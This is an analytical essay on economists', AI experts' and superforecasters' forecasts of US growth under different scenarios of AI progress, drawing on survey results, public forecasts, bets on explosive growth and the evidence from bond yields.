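The most detailed evidence about economists' views comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger and 14 colleagues. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

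Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match a human professional's reliability at no greater cost.

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all software jobs that take up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as fast as most people.
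- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can do the full range of factory work.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts of average US growth over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress (mean) | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 | Growth by 2050 if progress is rapid | 80% interval if progress is rapid |
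|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The economists' growth forecast for 2030 is slightly higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts, which range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The exception is the White House budget office, which forecasts 2.8 percent. If growth were 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, the economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050, but growth would still be below the 4.1 percent average from 1951 to 1973.

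The economists' overall forecast hardly depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. For 2030, they expect growth of 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these figures by the probability they give each scenario yields 2.5 percent. Doubling the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent, and reducing the other two probabilities in proportion, would raise the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points.

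A later survey fits this pattern. In February 2026, 54 economists on a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the questions. They gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but they also expected growth of 2.5 percent by 2030. Their forecast for 2050 was higher, at 3.0 percent. The two panels had different members, so the differences don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

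The samples are the survey's main weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey. They corrected for the economists' experience and location but didn't reweight the small group of AI experts. The survey may also underrepresent researchers at leading AI companies who expect the economy to double every few years, since they may be less willing to spend a day on a survey for $800.

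### Is the economists' interval fat-tailed?

The interval of 1 to 7 percent means that the median economist sees a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent if progress is rapid. It doesn't show how that 10 percent is distributed, so it can't show whether economists expect fat tails. Under a normal curve with the same interval, the chance of growth of 15 percent or more would be less than 1 in 700,000. An economist who puts that chance at 5 percent could give the same interval.

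Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each person's growth forecasts, then combined the curves to study the whole range of views. In a normal curve, the middle 80 percent of outcomes covers a range 1.9 times as wide as the middle 50 percent. For the economists' combined forecast of growth by 2030, the ratio is 2.1 overall and 2.2 with rapid progress. The combined forecast therefore has slightly fat tails, but these come entirely from differences between people, because each person's normal curve has thin tails. The method also capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the results, although some experts had forecast growth well above that.

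The medians also don't show the most extreme views. Assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of the economists put at least a 10 percent chance on growth of 10 percent or more by 2050, and a quarter of the AI experts put at least the same chance on growth of about 16 percent or more. These growth rates are five-year averages, so they describe a much stronger boom than a single year of growth at the same rate.

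At the other extreme, one economist and one superforecaster gave minus 100 percent growth as their 10th percentile for 2050. The economist saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a best case of 20 percent growth. The superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if AI reaches human-level general intelligence. Neither answer has much effect on a median, so the published interval of 1 to 7 percent reflects almost none of the boom and collapse risk these two described.

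### How respondents used history

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that useful technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. One economist, who wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, expected AI to spread faster, but not within five years. According to the institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

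Superforecasters relied even more on base rates. They gave past growth as the main reason for their forecasts, and no other group listed it among its top reasons. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the past, partly because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question.

History supports the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. Even if AI could do almost everything by 2030, companies would have had little time to use it. By 2050 they would have had twenty years, and in the growth models behind forecasts of a boom, machines that replace nearly all labour cheaply make the economy grow much faster. Someone who still expects 3.5 percent growth must believe that adoption takes even longer, that people will insist on human work, or that laws or shortages will hold AI back, unless they have not fully accepted the scenario. Respondents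 gave all three reasons, but few estimated how much each would reduce growth.

### Forecasts from AI companies

Public forecasts by people at AI companies are much higher than those in the survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists published forecasts by how much AI would add to annual growth. The table includes two of its entries, one from economists at Goldman Sachs and one from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The other forecasts in the table are cited by Karger and colleagues and by Moll and Imas. For the last two rows, the extra growth is the forecast growth rate minus 2 percentage points.

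| Forecaster | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (total factor productivity only) | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 2035 | About 0.15 |
| OECD, for labour productivity in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 8 to 13 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 28 or more |

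Some insiders predict even faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas treat this as growth of 100 percent a year, though doubling every four years would require only 19 percent a year.

A list of public statements overrepresents people with striking views, because a researcher who expects 3 percent growth has little reason to announce it. The survey probably includes too few people with such views. The range of opinion inside AI companies is therefore uncertain, and both the survey's median and the boldest public claims are poor guides to it.

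### What the bets imply

A bet gives people a reason to state odds they believe. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the side betting on growth of 15 percent by the end of 2033 risks $60,000 to win $240,000. William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Benjamin Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

At these four-to-one odds, the bet breaks even when the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower, so 20 percent isn't a shared estimate. Their actual estimates could be 25 and 15 percent, or 60 and 1 percent.

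The break-even calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner either way, but in a boom everyone is richer and an extra dollar matters less. If people are 15 percent richer and the value of a dollar falls in proportion, the break-even chance for MacAskill's side rises to about 22 percent. The stakes adjust for inflation but not for this effect. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, where the money might be worth more or less than usual. Nobody has to set money aside, so both sides must trust their opponents to honour the bet for up to seven years.

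Earlier bets used the same odds for a different event. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. He risked $1,000 worth of shares in an American stock fund against $4,000 worth from Sanders, which also gives a break-even chance of 20 percent. Caplan then made a similar bet with Barnett. People probably picked convenient odds that both sides could accept, since it would be a coincidence if 15 percent growth in one country within seven years and 30 percent growth worldwide within twenty were equally likely.

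### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the views of many more people, with far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected explosive growth would demand much higher interest rates, since people who expect to be far richer have less reason to save. In a standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + σ × expected growth

where the real rate excludes inflation and σ is risk aversion, as in Charles Jones's work on extinction risk. With impatience at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Expecting extinction would raise rates too, because savings are useless to people who won't live to spend them.

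Actual rates were much lower. Chow and colleagues report that the American 30-year real interest rate averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. No real rate in their data exceeded 5 percent. The American rate had risen to around 2.5 percent by 2025, but government borrowing and central bank policy could easily explain the increase.

Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom or a catastrophe, but investors could still see a 10 percent chance of one. The 31 percent figure assumes that everyone is certain of growth. If investors instead saw a 10 percent chance that people will be enormously richer in 30 years, a 30-year bond would lose about 10 percent of its value today, because a dollar paid in that richer future would be worth almost nothing to them. Spread over 30 years, that loss would raise the interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage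 points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by only 2.3 points. The real rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9 points above that year's average, so a rise of 0.35 points would be impossible to attribute to AI.

Changes in interest rates around news about AI could be more informative than the level of rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

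That is the opposite of what most people in AI would predict. But there were few releases, and other economic news also moved yields in those weeks. Investors may also have expected even better models. The result is some evidence that these releases didn't convince bond investors a boom was coming. It doesn't show that investors are right, since they have no more experience of advanced AI than anyone else.

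### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concludes from his collection that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Amodei would forecast similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this idea and concluded the opposite.

They measured how much each source of uncertainty and disagreement adds to the total variance (the squared standard deviation) of the combined forecast. Suppose forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and forecaster B gives it 10 percent, but they expect fairly similar growth in each scenario, about 6 to 8 percent with rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise. They disagree mostly about how likely rapid progress is, and differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance. The economists' actual forecasts of GDP growth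 look very different from this example.

| Source of variance | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

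About 98 percent of the disagreement among economists concerns growth within a scenario. More importantly, each economist's own uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement between them.

This is good evidence about the economists in the survey, but it is a weaker test of Cunningham's claim. Two people who choose "rapid progress" may imagine very different AI, and the method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because most written answers showed similar interpretations of the scenarios.

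The other weakness is more serious for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Another wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would be a poor guide to its state in 2050. If respondents disagree about AI progress between 2030 and 2050, the method counts that disagreement as one about economics too.

Moll and Imas's views are clearer evidence against Cunningham, because they expect AI's abilities to keep improving extremely fast but doubt that growth will soon reach double digits. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how the economy will respond. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also attributes the dispute to economics, specifically to economists' belief in bottlenecks.

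The two explanations overlap, though. Whether AI can do the last difficult tasks in a hospital or on a building site is a question about AI, but the answer also determines how much bottlenecks matter for growth. Someone who expects capable, cheap robots soon will think bottlenecks are temporary. The survey can't fully separate these beliefs. Cunningham is probably right about some of the largest gaps, such as the one between Acemoglu's forecast and Aschenbrenner's, because Acemoglu's estimate covers only AI that can do a small share of tasks.

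### Weak arguments and different starting points

Another explanation, from the August 2026 Asterisk essay *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, is that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change many minds, so people keep the views they started with. The tournament and its follow-up fit this well, since months of discussion barely changed anyone's views.

Weak arguments alone should leave people unsure, but some of these forecasts are quite confident. A superforecaster who gave the AI experts' 25 percent even a quarter of the weight would have moved from 5 to 10 percent. Instead, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent. They must also have doubted the experts' judgement, perhaps because specialists often overestimate how much their own field will change the world. The experts may have thought that superforecasters, whose records come from questions about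 the next few months or years, had no special skill at forecasting the rest of the century.

Forecasters' starting points depend on what they study. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes an October 2025 seminar at Stanford, where Tamay Besiroglu contrasted AI researchers' forecasts with a survey of leading growth economists. Economists have spent decades explaining why growth stays near 2 percent, while AI researchers have watched their systems improve faster than most experts predicted. Moll and Imas suggest that technologists may also be prone to motivated reasoning or drawn in by the elegant mathematics of growth theory. Economists are similarly tempted, since a boom would make many of their models obsolete.

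If this explanation is right, evidence should change forecasters' minds more than debate does. New AI systems provide evidence about capabilities every few months, but evidence about growth under highly capable AI can come only from an economy that uses it widely. Forecasters could therefore come to agree about what AI can do and still disagree about growth for years.
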